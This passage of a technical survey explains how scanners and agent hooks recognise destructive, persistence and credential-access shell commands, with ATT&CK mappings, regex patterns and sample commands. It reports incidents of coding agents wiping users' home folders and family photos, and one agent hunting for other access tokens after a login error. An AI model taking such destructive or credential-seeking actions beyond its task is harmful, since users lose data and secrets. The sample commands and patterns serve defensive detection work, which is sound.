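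Atomic Red Team, an open library of small tests, supplies commands for many of those techniques. Each test imitates one attacker behaviour and is filed under an ATT&CK number. Security teams usually run the tests on a spare machine to check whether their monitoring detects them. Testing a pattern-based scanner takes less preparation because the scanner only reads text. Atomic Red Team's file for log clearing is *T1685.006*, and its first two tests are both called `rm -rf`. To test the log rule above, the rule's author can copy the commands from this file and pass them to the scanner without executing them.

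A rule that passes those two tests may still miss most of the technique. MITRE's guidance for detecting log clearing on macOS mentions `rm`, `truncate` (which cuts a file to a given length) and `echo` with a `>` that overwrites the file. All three can empty a log, but the invented rule matches only `rm`. A chart that colours in every technique with at least one rule would still colour in T1685.006.

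Such charts, called heatmaps, are a popular way to present coverage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a project, Summiting the Pyramid, that also measures how many implementations of a technique a rule covers and how good the detection is. A scanner's author can get some of the same benefit by counting how many forms of each technique the rules catch, instead of counting techniques. For log clearing, the result would be one out of three.

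CARE's evaluation also uses Atomic Red Team. Liu and colleagues took 137 of the 220 dangerous commands in their main test from the library. To keep the test fair, they kept closely related commands from the same Atomic Red Team file on the same side of the split between tuning and testing. However, most of the rules and most of the dangerous commands come from the same catalogue of behaviours, ATT&CK. If ATT&CK leaves out some kind of damage that agents cause, the rules will tend to miss it and the test will tend not to reveal the gap.

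### Destroyed data or removed evidence?

A command's ATT&CK label can depend on more than its text. For example, `rm -rf /var/log/*` deletes a Linux machine's system logs. CARE's dataset lists it as an example of T1485, Data Destruction, but Atomic Red Team files `rm -rf` tests for log clearing under T1685.006.

Both labels are defensible. Logs are data, and the command deletes them in bulk. But MITRE's *Data Destruction* defines that technique by its purpose, interrupting the availability of systems and services. It adds that `rm` often removes only the pointers to files, so specialists can recover the contents. Attackers usually delete logs to hide an intrusion, which is how MITRE describes T1685.006. Neither description applies if an agent runs the command because a developer asked it to free up disk space.

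The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has faced the same overlap in mapping ATT&CK to VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents. Its *T1070.002 Clear Linux or Mac System Logs* relates the old number to both destroying data and tampering with logs. For the new number, its *T1685.006 Clear Linux or Mac System Logs* lists log tampering and disabling controls.

MITRE's detection guidance avoids the problem by using context that a scanner receiving one line of text doesn't have. On Linux, the guidance is to look for the command together with abnormal deletions and unusual child processes. On macOS, it is to look for accounts without administrator rights or an odd chain of parent processes.

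The choice of label matters mainly to whoever reads the alert, since the scanner should stop and ask in either case. Someone who reads "data destruction" may restore a backup, while someone who reads "log clearing" may look for an intruder, and the wrong label can waste hours. The safest description is "deletes system logs", because the command's text supports it, with both ATT&CK technique numbers attached as possibilities.

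Automatic labelling runs into the same difficulty. *RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, uses a language model to explain what a shell command does and why someone would run it, then maps the explanation to ATT&CK tactics and techniques. The system can also look up documentation for unfamiliar programs. This should help an analyst faced with a long, garbled command. For `rm -rf /var/log/*`, it is easy to explain what the command does, but its purpose is a guess unless the model is also told who ran it and why.

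Labelling gets easier with more context. Someone who reads a summary of a whole operation can usually tell whether the attacker deleted logs to cause damage or to hide. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted the methods from the summaries and mapped them to v18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted an existing entry.

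### A catalogue of attackers, applied to agents

Every observation had a number, but Guru and colleagues concluded that the numbers didn't capture what made the most dangerous accounts dangerous. Their clearest case is a group that ran a spying campaign with Claude Code and received the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, compared with 16 techniques for the median account. But several low-risk accounts used more than 30, and across the whole dataset the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27).

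The group stood out because its AI agent chained the stages of an attack together and decided for itself what to do next. ATT&CK had no number for that kind of orchestration, or for attacks that an AI carries out with no human involved, and Anthropic says it is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could grow. Anthropic makes the model the attackers used, and it chose accounts it had enough detail about, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. The gap, however, is easy to check against the catalogue. The two prompt injection techniques in v20 don't fill it, because they describe how instructions get into a model, not how an agent chains its steps together.

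An ATT&CK number for orchestration would be of little use to a scanner like CARE, because orchestration is a property of a sequence of commands. A program that reads a whole session could use one.

Honest mistakes fit ATT&CK even less well. The catalogue records what adversaries do, and its descriptions typically begin with "Adversaries may". When an agent runs `git reset --hard` and wipes out uncommitted changes, T1485 describes the effect fairly well, but there is no adversary, and an alert labelled "Data Destruction" may lead a security team to investigate an attack that never happened. The developer would rather know whether the changes can be recovered and whether the command was part of the task, and ATT&CK has no field for either. A scanner meant mainly to catch accidents would probably do better to define its own groups, like Destructive Command Guard's packs, and add ATT&CK numbers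 only to rules where an attacker is a realistic explanation.

Another way to organise rules is by past incident. A rule against searching settings files for access tokens could cite the case in Anthropic's incident log where an agent did this after a login error, without implying that someone had attacked the agent. However, rules based on incidents would leave gaps, because they would cover only problems that have already happened and that somebody chose to report.

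A cited incident also has to involve the behaviour that the rule blocks, which is easy to get wrong. For example, according to ATT&CK's entry for log clearing, a group called TeamTNT removed system logs from `/var/log/syslog`, but the entry doesn't give the command. This supports having a rule about deleted logs but not any particular pattern, because the group may have used `rm`, `truncate` or something else.

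## How do scanners recognise commands that destroy data?

ATT&CK classifies most deliberate data destruction under one or two techniques, but the commands that cause it have little in common. Rule writers have to work out which part of each command shows that it destroys data.

| Form | Example | Main signal | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive forced deletion | `rm -rf ~/` | Flags and target | Data Destruction, T1485 |
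| Overwriting a disk | `dd if=image.iso of=/dev/sda` | Target | Disk Content Wipe, T1561.001 |
| Formatting a disk | `mkfs.ext4 /dev/sdb1` | Head | Disk Wipe, T1561 |
| Discarding uncommitted work in Git | `git reset --hard` | Subcommand and flag | T1485 fits the effect, but rarely the situation |
| Destroying a database | `psql -c "DROP TABLE users"` | Text inside an operand | T1485 |
| Destroying cloud resources | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | Subcommand | T1485 |

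A subcommand is the word that follows the head and selects which job a large program such as `git` or `aws` does.

### Reading the head, the flags and the target

With `rm`, the head means little, since developers delete files all day. The flags say more, but people write them in many ways. Destructive Command Guard recognises `rm -rf`, `rm -fr`, `rm -r -f` and `rm --recursive --force`, among other forms. One of its patterns shows why that takes several rules:

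```
rm\s+-[a-zA-Z]*[rR][a-zA-Z]*f[a-zA-Z]*
```

The pattern allows other letters before, between or after the `r` and the `f`, so it matches `-rf` and `-Rvf`. But the `r` must come before the `f` in the same word, so the reversed form (`-fr`) and the separated form (`-r -f`) need their own patterns.

Whether `dd` destroys data depends on its target, which is given after `of=`. `of=backup.img` creates an ordinary file, while `of=/dev/sda` overwrites a disk, because Linux presents disks as files under `/dev`. `mkfs` creates an empty file system, and people seldom run it for anything but formatting, so a rule can match the command name alone.

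The hook's disk pack covers both programs, along with tools that change partition tables. The hook's documentation does not include this pack in its list of defaults, but Vaughan's independent guide for Codex users, *Destructive Command Defence in Depth*, describes disk protection as always on. Anyone who depends on the pack can check whether it is enabled with `dcg packs --verbose`, which lists the enabled packs.

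The danger in a database command comes from the quoted SQL (the language of database queries), which the shell doesn't interpret. The head `psql` starts a program that developers mostly use to look at data. Sometimes a missing word makes the SQL dangerous. `DELETE FROM users WHERE id = 7` removes one user, but without the `WHERE` part it removes them all, so the hook's pack for SQLite databases looks for `DELETE` without `WHERE`.

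Destructive commands in cloud tools are usually named for what they do, such as `terminate-instances`, which deletes rented servers. In other tools, a single flag can make a command destructive. For example, `docker compose down` stops a project's containers, and adding `-v` also deletes the volumes that store their data.

### Two deleted home folders

On 8 December 2025, the Reddit user u/LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped the home folder on their Mac. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user had asked for a clean-up of packages in an old repository, and the agent ran this:

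```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three targets look like ordinary project folders, but the fourth is the user's home folder. According to the technology site @IT, which retells Docker's longer account, the user lost the desktop, documents, years of projects, family photos and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Without the keychain, Claude Code lost its login and could no longer reach its servers.

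A month earlier, a user had reported the same result from a different cause in GitHub issue 12637. Claude Code had created a folder named "~" by mistake. It later tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, without quotation marks, so the shell replaced the `~` with the path of the home folder before starting `rm`.

Both accounts rest on what the users reported, and Docker, which publicised them, sells sandboxes for agents. But readers can know what these commands do without trusting the users or Docker, because any Unix-like shell expands an unquoted `~` this way.

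A rule that checks only the command name and flags can't distinguish either command from `rm -rf tests/`. The `rm_rf_root` pattern in goose matches the December command because it contains a slash, but it would also match `rm -rf tests/`. It doesn't match the November command, which has no slash.

A target-aware rule takes the operands one at a time and works out which folder each refers to. Suppose that a user called Ana has a project in `/Users/ana/shop`, and the agent is working there:

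| Target as written | Folder that `rm` would delete | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `tests/` | `/Users/ana/shop/tests` | Inside the project |
| `~/` | `/Users/ana` | The whole home folder |
| `~` | `/Users/ana` | The whole home folder |
| `'~'` or `./~` | `/Users/ana/shop/~` | Inside the project |

The scanner should base its verdict on the most dangerous target in the list, even if the other three are harmless folders. The last row also contains the fix for the November case. A refusal that suggested `rm -rf ./~` would have let the agent remove the stray folder and continue.

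To do this properly, a scanner needs the project's location and the home folder's path, both of which CARE receives. A regex can manage a rough version without them:

```
rm\s+-rf\s+(.*\s)?(~|\$HOME)/?(\s|$)
```

The part `(.*\s)?` allows other targets before the home folder, and the ending requires the path to stop there. The pattern matches the commands from both incidents but not `rm -rf ~/shop/build` or `rm -rf ./~`. Like the looser version of the system-folder pattern, it wrongly flags `rm -rf build && ls ~` unless the scanner splits the line into separate commands first. OpenAI says that Codex splits simple chains of commands before it checks them against a user's rules, then applies the most restrictive result.

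The pattern includes `$HOME`, another way of writing the home folder's path, because of a more recent group of accidents. Willison (2026) quotes a 16 July statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A rule can recognise the name `$HOME`, but the folder it refers to depends on the state of the shell when the command runs.

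Some agents now have their own rules about deletion targets. Claude Code lets users allow every `rm` command with the rule `Bash(rm:*)`, but it still treats certain paths as dangerous to remove. On macOS, Anthropic added `/private/etc`, `/private/var`, `/private/tmp` and `/private/home` to these paths. macOS keeps the contents of `/etc`, `/var` and `/tmp` under `/private`, so a list with only the short names would miss commands that use the full paths.

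### Telling destruction from routine cleaning

The location a command targets is the easiest clue to use. Destructive Command Guard's exception for temporary folders also covers `$TMPDIR`, the variable that holds the temporary folder's path, written with or without quotation marks and braces.

The hook also blocks forced deletion of build folders, although agents delete and rebuild these constantly. If a developer asks an agent to remove the old build and the agent runs `rm -rf ./build`, the hook blocks the command unless somebody has put it on the allowlist. The hook's documentation shows how to allow this exact command for one project, with a reason that colleagues can review.

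By default, *CC Safety Net*, an open-source hook by the developer kenryu42, permits `rm -rf` inside the folder where the agent is working and blocks it for destructive targets elsewhere. A "paranoid" setting also blocks forced deletion inside the folder. kenryu42 wrote the hook after an agent wiped hours of work and it became clear that written instructions to the agent were too weak a safeguard.

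The default spares users most questions about deleting `build` and `node_modules`, and it would have stopped both home-folder deletions if the agent was working in a project folder. But a rule based only on the working folder treats the source code in `src` like `build`, and `rm -rf ./src` is one of the catastrophes that Destructive Command Guard was created to prevent. A short list of folder names that are safe to delete would probably serve most projects better than either default, provided it matches whole names.

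#### Commands that only mention a deletion

A scanner also has to recognise when a dangerous command appears only as text and won't run. `grep "git reset --hard" documentation.md` searches a manual for a phrase, and `echo "never run git reset --hard"` prints a warning. Destructive Command Guard divides a command into spans and labels each by its role. It checks command words and unquoted arguments, skips comments and single-quoted text, and assigns a lower priority to quoted arguments passed to known-safe programs such as `grep`. If it can't identify a span's role, it treats the text as executable.

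Quotation marks alone don't reliably show whether text will be executed. In `bash -c "git reset --hard"`, `bash -c` executes the quoted text, so the hook checks it as code. Similarly, in the database example, `psql -c` sends its quoted text to the database as an instruction. The rule therefore has to account for what each program does with its operand, since `grep` only searches for the text it is given.

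#### Whether anyone can undo the loss

Deletions of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether the data can be recovered. A package manager can download `node_modules` again, but nobody can rebuild last week's unsaved edits. Rules partly account for this by using names and flags to estimate recoverability, and they can exclude preview modes such as `git clean -n`.

A command rarely shows whether a backup exists. @IT reports that in January 2026 a user had Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, tidy his wife's desktop. It deleted at least 15,000 files, including 15 years of family photos, and bypassed the Mac's bin. The family got them back only because Apple's iCloud had kept copies for 30 days. A scanner could not have distinguished this deletion from the same one on a computer without iCloud.

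Commands that delete backups deserve a high severity. Destructive Command Guard has packs for backup programs such as Borg and restic, covering commands that delete archives or remove old snapshots. Such a command may leave every working file intact, so the harm appears only when someone later needs the backup.

### Git commands that discard work

Git's history includes committed changes but not uncommitted edits, and several everyday commands discard those edits without asking for confirmation. Most of these commands don't need a path that looks dangerous, and `git reset --hard` includes no file path at all.

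Rules for Git therefore depend on subcommands and flags, and a harmless command is often one flag away from a destructive one. These pairs come from Destructive Command Guard:

| Blocked | What it can destroy | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `git checkout -- file.txt` | Uncommitted edits to the file | `git checkout -b feature` |
| `git restore file.txt` | Uncommitted edits to the file | `git restore --staged file.txt` |
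| `git clean -f` | Files that Git doesn't track | `git clean -n` |
| `git push --force` | Colleagues' commits on the server | `git push --force-with-lease` |

In the second row, `git restore --staged` only removes a file from the list of changes for the next commit and leaves the edits alone. Adding `--worktree` makes the command discard the edits too, so the hook blocks it. Because the hook checks safe patterns first, the safe pattern for `--staged` has to exclude commands that also contain `--worktree`. Otherwise, the hook would allow those commands before checking them against the destructive pattern.

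Case also matters. The hook blocks `git branch -D`, which deletes a branch without checking whether its work has been merged. The lower-case `git branch -d` refuses if work would be lost. A scanner that ignores case, as goose's does, could not flag one without flagging the other.

*CC Safety Net* and Destructive Command Guard block mostly the same Git commands, but they make exceptions in different cases. Both block `git reset --hard`, `git checkout --`, `git clean -f`, `git push --force` and `git stash clear`, which deletes all the changes a user has set aside. Both allow `git checkout -b`.

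Destructive Command Guard makes an exception for failed rebases. `git pull --rebase` fetches colleagues' commits and replays the user's own on top. If it fails partway, the usual fix is to discard the half-finished files with `git checkout -- .` or `git restore`. The hook's rules block both commands, which used to leave agents stuck until a person stepped in. The hook now checks for the folders `.git/rebase-merge/` and `.git/rebase-apply/`, which exist while a rebase is in progress. If it finds either, it allows commands that match any of four rules about discarding file changes.

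A rebase sometimes finishes but leaves the files in disorder, typically because the user's stashed changes conflicted with the new commits. The user can then issue a permit with `dcg rebase-recover`. It lasts two minutes by default and ten at most, and covers only the first matching command. `git reset --hard`, `git clean -f` and `git push --force` stay blocked throughout.

*CC Safety Net* has an optional worktree mode that relaxes its rules on discarding local changes inside linked worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to the same repository. Developers often give an agent one of these for a single task. Vaughan considers the loss there small because the main branch is untouched. That holds for the developer's own files, but an agent that has worked in a worktree for three hours without committing can lose all of that work. The rebase exception exposes less work because it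 applies only while something has already gone wrong.

*CC Safety Net* also explains why a sandbox doesn't replace these rules. An agent needs write access to the project folder, and `git reset --hard` writes only inside that folder, so the operating system allows it.

### The built-in check in Codex CLI

In September 2025, OpenAI added a check for dangerous commands to Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal. The change, titled *core*, checked each command's name and first argument. It flagged `git reset`, `git rm`, `rm -f` and `rm -rf`, including inside simple `bash -lc` scripts. Codex asked the user before running a flagged command, even in a sandbox, unless the user had already approved it. OpenAI later removed the Git commands from the check.

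This test was deliberately broad and flagged even plain `git reset`, which only unstages changes. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the Git checks because they got in the way of harmless work such as `git push --force-with-lease`. It wanted to reserve the list for truly destructive shell commands, and kept the checks for `rm`, including when it follows `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator's rights.

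Vaughan reports that version 0.144.5, released on 16 July 2026, extended the check to more forms of forced `rm` and gave clearer reasons for rejecting a command. He cites OpenAI's release notes but doesn't list the new forms. They probably include variants such as `rm -r -f`, because the original test recognised only two spellings of the flag. His account needs some caution, because he dates the first check to March 2026, six months after OpenAI added it, and says it catches `git reset --hard`, which OpenAI had removed from the check in February.

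The release came on the same day as Sottiaux's statement about deleted home folders, though Vaughan doesn't connect the two. Recognising more spellings of `rm -rf` would catch more such deletions. But if the check still ignores the target, as the original code did, a developer sees the same approval prompt for `rm -rf "$HOME"` as for deleting an old build folder, and may approve it just as quickly.

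## How do scanners recognise persistence and credential access?

Commands that set up persistence or read credentials usually have no warning sign like the flags in `rm -rf`, which hint at deletion. They start with `echo`, `cat`, `cp` and other programs that agents run constantly, and the danger comes from the file or service they touch. An `echo` command that adds a line to `notes.txt` is harmless, but if it adds the line to `~/.bashrc`, the shell will execute that line every time the user opens a terminal.

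Persistence means arranging for code to run again, or for access to stay open, after the current session ends. Credential access means getting the passwords, keys or tokens that let someone act as the user. Attackers often want both. For example, the worm Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread through software packages in 2026, installed background services on victims' machines and collected their private keys. Liu and colleagues assign 13 of CARE's 139 pattern rules to persistence and 25 to credentials.

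### Four places that outlast a session

On Linux, persistence rules mostly watch these places:

| Place | ATT&CK sub-technique | What a rule tests | Legitimate work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Cron, T1053.003 | `crontab` with a new schedule, or a write to the folders that hold schedules | Setting up a nightly backup |
| System services | Systemd Service, T1543.002 | `systemctl enable`, or a write to a service's settings file | Installing a web server |
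| Shell start-up files | Unix Shell Configuration Modification, T1546.004 | A write to `~/.bashrc`, `/etc/profile` and similar files | Making a newly installed program available in the terminal |
| Authorised SSH keys | SSH Authorized Keys, T1098.004 | A write to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` | Giving a colleague access to a server |

Cron runs jobs at set times, and the `crontab` command shows or replaces a user's schedule. Suppose Ana asks her agent to back up her project every night at two. A common way to add the job is:

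```
(crontab -l; echo "0 2 * * * /Users/ana/backup.sh") | crontab -
```

`crontab -l` prints the existing schedule, `echo` adds a line to it, and `crontab -` installs the combined list. Malware can use the same kind of command. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) describes Kinsing, a program whose cron job downloaded and ran scripts every minute. A rule can detect that a command installs a job, but the scanner would have to open `backup.sh` to find out what the job does.

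The flags of `crontab` distinguish installing a schedule from viewing one. Elastic's *Potential Persistence via Cron Job*, a deprecated rule for searching logs, ignores `crontab` when its arguments include `-l` (list), `-e` (edit), `-r` (remove) or a request for help. These exemptions make sense for detecting persistence, but `crontab -r` deletes the user's whole schedule, so a scanner that uses them should also have a data destruction rule that matches `crontab -r`.

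Software installations and routine administration also create scheduled jobs, so MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Job* suggests looking for changes that don't correlate with known software or patch cycles. Unlike a scanner, an analyst who finds a new job in the logs can check whether it came with a software update.

#### Lines in a start-up file

A shell automatically runs certain start-up files, depending on how it starts. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Event Triggered Execution*, every login shell on the system uses `/etc/profile`, while `~/.bashrc` belongs to one user and runs when, for example, that user opens another terminal tab. The Mac equivalent of `~/.bashrc` is `~/.zshrc`. Changing `/etc/profile` typically requires administrator rights, but an agent can change the start-up files of the user it runs as without them.

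Many installers add a line to these files so that the shell can find a new program. A rule can at least ignore commands that only read them:

```
>>?\s*"?(~|\$HOME)/\.(bashrc|bash_profile|profile|zshrc)\b
```

The pattern requires a redirection (`>` or `>>`) directly before the file's path, and `\b` marks the end of a word. It matches `echo 'export PATH="$HOME/bin:$PATH"' >> ~/.bashrc` but not `cat ~/.bashrc`, which only reads the file. It misses `cp new-settings ~/.bashrc`, which replaces the file without redirection, so the scanner also needs a list of programs that write to their operands.

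By contrast, the scanner grith adds 3.0 to a command's risk score wherever the bare string `.bashrc` appears, according to its *Command structure analysis*. Reading the file therefore scores as high as changing it. This is crude but partly justified, because developers often keep access tokens in their start-up files.

#### Keys that let someone in

SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine, can use a pair of keys instead of a password. The user keeps the private key, and the server lists the matching public key in `authorized_keys`. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Manipulation* (2020) explains that an attacker who adds a public key can log in as an existing user. Changing that user's password doesn't remove the key.

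Ordinary work often changes `authorized_keys`. Elastic's log rule for the file, *SSH Authorized Keys File Activity*, therefore exempts the text editor `vim`, the copying program `scp`, a Google program that manages cloud machines, and Puppet and Chef, which configure servers automatically. It can do this because the log records which program changed the file. A scanner has to predict the change from the command, which may not name the file at all. For example, `ssh-copy-id ana@server` runs the standard tool for adding a key to `authorized_keys` on a remote server.

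When a scanner asks the user about a new key, it should ask whose key it is. The scanner can't determine this from the command, because the label at the end of a public key, such as `ana@laptop`, can be any text.

#### Hooks in a repository

Developers' machines have other places where files run automatically. Git can run hook scripts before a commit or after a merge, and its `core.hooksPath` setting sets where it looks for them. The blocklist in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) covers changes to this setting, along with writes to cron, to systemd (the service manager on most Linux systems) and to the folder of programs that launch when the desktop starts. It applies to every agent, including the one that coordinates the others.

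Setting `core.hooksPath` also has legitimate uses. Husky, a popular tool for JavaScript projects, sets it so that a team's checks run before each commit. The blocklist also covers `git config --global`, which an agent on a new machine may need to set the user's email address.

Madatha traces each rule to an incident, but the link is weak for the rule on cron and systemd. For that rule, Madatha cites the 2024 attack on xz-utils, a set of compression tools, in which the attacker built a backdoor into a software library rather than adding a cron job or systemd service. The rule may still be worthwhile, since plenty of malware does add them.

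### Starting a service and enabling it

A service is a program that runs in the background, such as a web server or a database. Under systemd, each service has a unit file, and the `ExecStart` line in that file gives the command to run. `systemctl start nginx` starts the web server nginx now, but it won't start again after a reboot unless it is enabled. `systemctl enable nginx` sets it to start at every boot, and adding `--now` also starts it immediately.

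grith builds this difference into its rule. A match on `systemctl` normally adds 2.0 to the risk score, but the scanner skips it for `start`, `stop`, `restart`, `status` and other routine subcommands. `enable`, `disable` and `daemon-reload`, which makes systemd reread its unit files, still count. With the 1.0 that grith's examples give any shell command, `systemctl enable nginx` would score at least 3.0. In the same examples, a command with a score of 1.0 runs and one with 4.0 waits for review.

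A persistence rule can reasonably exempt `stop`, since stopping a service leaves nothing behind. The exemption would be wrong for the whole scanner, because stopping the audit system is a different kind of threat and needs its own rule.

CARE seems to be much stricter. Its published list puts `systemctl` and `crontab` in a persistence class based on the command head alone, with a base score of 0.80 that other evidence can only raise. Under the default thresholds, that score is enough for CARE to deny the command without consulting the judge. CARE would refuse `systemctl status nginx` and `crontab -l`, which change nothing, unless its complete list of about 250 heads treats subcommands separately.

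A scanner that watches only for `enable` commands would miss changes to a service that already starts at boot. Editing that service's `ExecStart` line makes the next boot run a different program. MITRE ATT&CK's *Create or Modify System Process* (2020) lists altered unit files alongside new ones. It also records that the group TeamPCP used services belonging to an ordinary user. The unit files for these services are in the user's home folder, so a rule limited to system folders would miss them.

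One of Elastic's log rules monitors both kinds of folder but exempts package managers such as `dpkg` and `dnf`, which routinely put unit files there. On Debian and Ubuntu, `apt install nginx` normally starts the web server and sets it to run at every boot, although the command contains neither `systemctl` nor the path of a unit file. To catch every new service, a scanner would have to stop many ordinary installations.

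### Where the credentials are

For credential access, rules mostly look for the places where people and programs keep secrets.

| Credential | Where it usually is | Harmless reason to look there | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password hashes | `/etc/shadow` | Checking whether an account is locked | OS Credential Dumping, T1003 |
| Private keys | `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, `.pem` and `.key` files | Logging in to a server | Private Keys, T1552.004 |
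| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws/credentials` | Finding out which account a deployment will use | Unsecured Credentials, T1552 |
| Shell history | `~/.bash_history` | Finding a command from last week | Unsecured Credentials, T1552 |
| Environment variables | The memory of running programs | Checking a setting | Unsecured Credentials, T1552 |

The last three rows give only a parent technique, T1552, which is the closest general fit for secrets that someone has left lying around.

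Despite its name, `/etc/passwd` on modern Linux systems contains account names and settings that any user may read. The password hashes are in `/etc/shadow`, which ordinary users cannot read. A rule that treats the two files alike will mostly flag harmless commands.

Key file extensions are also ambiguous. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists `.pem`, `.key`, `.pgp` and `.cer` among the common ones, but a `.pem` file may hold a private key or a public certificate that a website sends to every visitor. A developer checking when a certificate expires may well run a command on a `.pem` file that contains no secret.

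Shell history is sensitive because people sometimes type a password or token as part of a command, and the shell saves the line. grith gives `.bash_history` the same 3.0 as the start-up files.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to pass a token without writing it into the code. No file path gives them away, so a rule has to recognise the commands that print them:

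```
(^|[;&|]\s*)(env|printenv)\s*($|[|>;&])
```

One credential-access pattern matches `env` or `printenv` with no operand, which prints every environment variable. It also matches `env` when the output is piped, as in `env | grep AWS`. It doesn't match `env NODE_ENV=test npm test`, where `env` only sets one variable and starts the tests. To catch a command that prints one secret by name, the scanner needs a second pattern for variable names that contain words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET`.

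The first sign of trouble is sometimes a search for a credential. Splunk's *Detection* maps a Linux rule for commands that look for SSH private keys to T1552.004. This kind of rule suits agents well, since the agent in Anthropic's log that looked for other access tokens after a login error began with this kind of search. A developer normally knows where the right key is, so a search of the whole disk for files named `id_rsa` is worth questioning even before anything has opened one.

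### Reading a secret, changing a system file

Most system files contain nothing secret. Any user can read the operating system's version or the default terminal settings, and only changing them does harm. But an attacker only needs to read a credential to use it, because a copy works as well as the original.

Reading a credential file is especially risky when an agent does it, because the harness adds the command's output to the prompt for the next model call. If an agent runs `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` and the model runs on a provider's servers, the key leaves the machine without an upload command, and a copy may remain in the saved transcript. The user can delete an unwanted line from a start-up file, but the only dependable remedy for an exposed key is to replace it everywhere it grants access.

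CARE assigns each path in a command a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the kind of file and on whether the command reads or writes. Liu and colleagues speak of four categories, though their table has five:

| Category | Example paths | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | `/dev/sda`, `/etc/shadow`, `id_rsa` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret | `~/.ssh/id_*`, `~/.aws/credentials` | 0.85 | 0.85 |
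| Sensitive system files | `/etc/`, `/boot/`, `/var/log/` | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Top-level system folders | `/`, `/etc`, `/usr` | 0 | 1.00, only for destructive commands |
| Project and temporary files | The working folder, `/tmp` | 0 | 0 |

Applied to three commands, the table gives these path scores:

| Command | Access | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| `cat /etc/os-release` | Reads the operating system's version | 0.10 |
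| `echo x >> /etc/profile` | Appends to a start-up file for all users | 0.70 |
| `cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa` | Reads a private key | 1.00 or 0.85 |

The first two commands touch files in the same folder and differ only in the kind of access. A blocklist entry for `/etc/` would stop both or neither. If a command includes several paths, CARE takes the highest score and combines it with its other evidence.

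The private key fits both the critical and the secret category, so it has two possible scores, and the choice could affect the verdict. CARE denies a borderline command without consulting its judge if the command reads or writes a secret path, but for critical paths the published condition covers only writes. Taken literally, that condition would send a borderline command that read `/etc/shadow` to the judge unless another rule had already stopped it. Liu and colleagues probably didn't intend that, since they describe any access to a secret-bearing path as dangerous.

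CARE classifies a command as a read or a write mainly by the command head. `cat`, `grep` and `find` count as reads, while `cp`, `mv`, `tee`, `chmod` and any redirection count as writes. This is too coarse for a program that does both. For example, `cp /etc/os-release build/` reads a system file and writes to the project, but the published formula applies one access type to the whole command, so the system file would score 0.70 as if the command had changed it. A scanner would have to assign an access type to each operand to avoid this.

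The category examples also cover `/etc/profile` but not `~/.bashrc` or `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, so recognising changes to those two files probably depends on CARE's pattern rules. Many projects keep passwords and tokens in a `.env` file in the working folder, where reading scores 0. An agent that works on a web application is more likely to open that file than `/etc/shadow`. Secrets turn up in other project files too. In a study of 6,145 agent configuration files from public repositories, Madatha reports a 3.18% hit rate for credential patterns. A team can add `.env` to the secret category, but the agent will then need permission to read it whenever a wrong setting breaks the application.

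### Deployment work that needs a key

Copying finished software to a server usually requires a private key, so a rule that stops every command involving one also stops deployments. All of the following commands contain the path of Ana's private key or, in one case, of its public half:

| Command | What happens to the key |
|---|---|
| `ssh -i ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 ana@server` | SSH uses it to log in, and it stays on the machine |
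| `scp -i ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 shop.tgz ana@server:` | `scp` uses it to send another file |
| `scp ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 ana@server:` | `scp` sends the key itself |
| `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | The key appears in the agent's prompt |
| `chmod 600 ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Only its owner can read it from now on |
| `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub` | Only the public key appears, which people share freely |

SSH proves that the user has the private key without sending it to the server, so logging in doesn't expose the key the way printing or copying it does. Log rules approximate this distinction by exempting certain programs. Elastic's Windows rule *Attempted Private Key Access* flags new processes whose arguments contain `.pem` or `.id_rsa`, unless the program is in the folder of Microsoft's OpenSSH tools. It also exempts `icacls`, which changes file permissions, like `chmod` on Linux.

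However, exempting an entire program allows too much. The two `scp` commands name the same key, but one uses it to log in, as `-i` indicates, while the other sends it as a file. A rule that distinguishes them has to account for what each `scp` flag means. The last row needs a rule about file names, because the example path `~/.ssh/id_*` in CARE's secret category, taken literally, includes public keys.

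Naming a secret key in a command can be enough to make CARE deny a harmless deployment. In CARE's published trace of one such deployment, the command `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a build folder to another machine. It scored 0.345, just below the 0.35 at which CARE denies a command outright, and the judge then allowed it. `rsync` commonly connects through SSH, which finds the user's usual key by itself, so the command names no key and its path score was 0. If the agent had named a key from the secret category, the path score would have been 0.85. The path score counts for 30% of the total, so the total would have risen to 0.60 and CARE would have denied the command without sending it to the judge.

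Ana could put the exact deployment command on an allow list, as long as the entry doesn't permit other destinations. She could also store the key on separate hardware, which MITRE ATT&CK recommends where possible. SSH could still use the key to log in, but `cat` couldn't print the private key because it wouldn't be on the disk.

### A read now and an upload later

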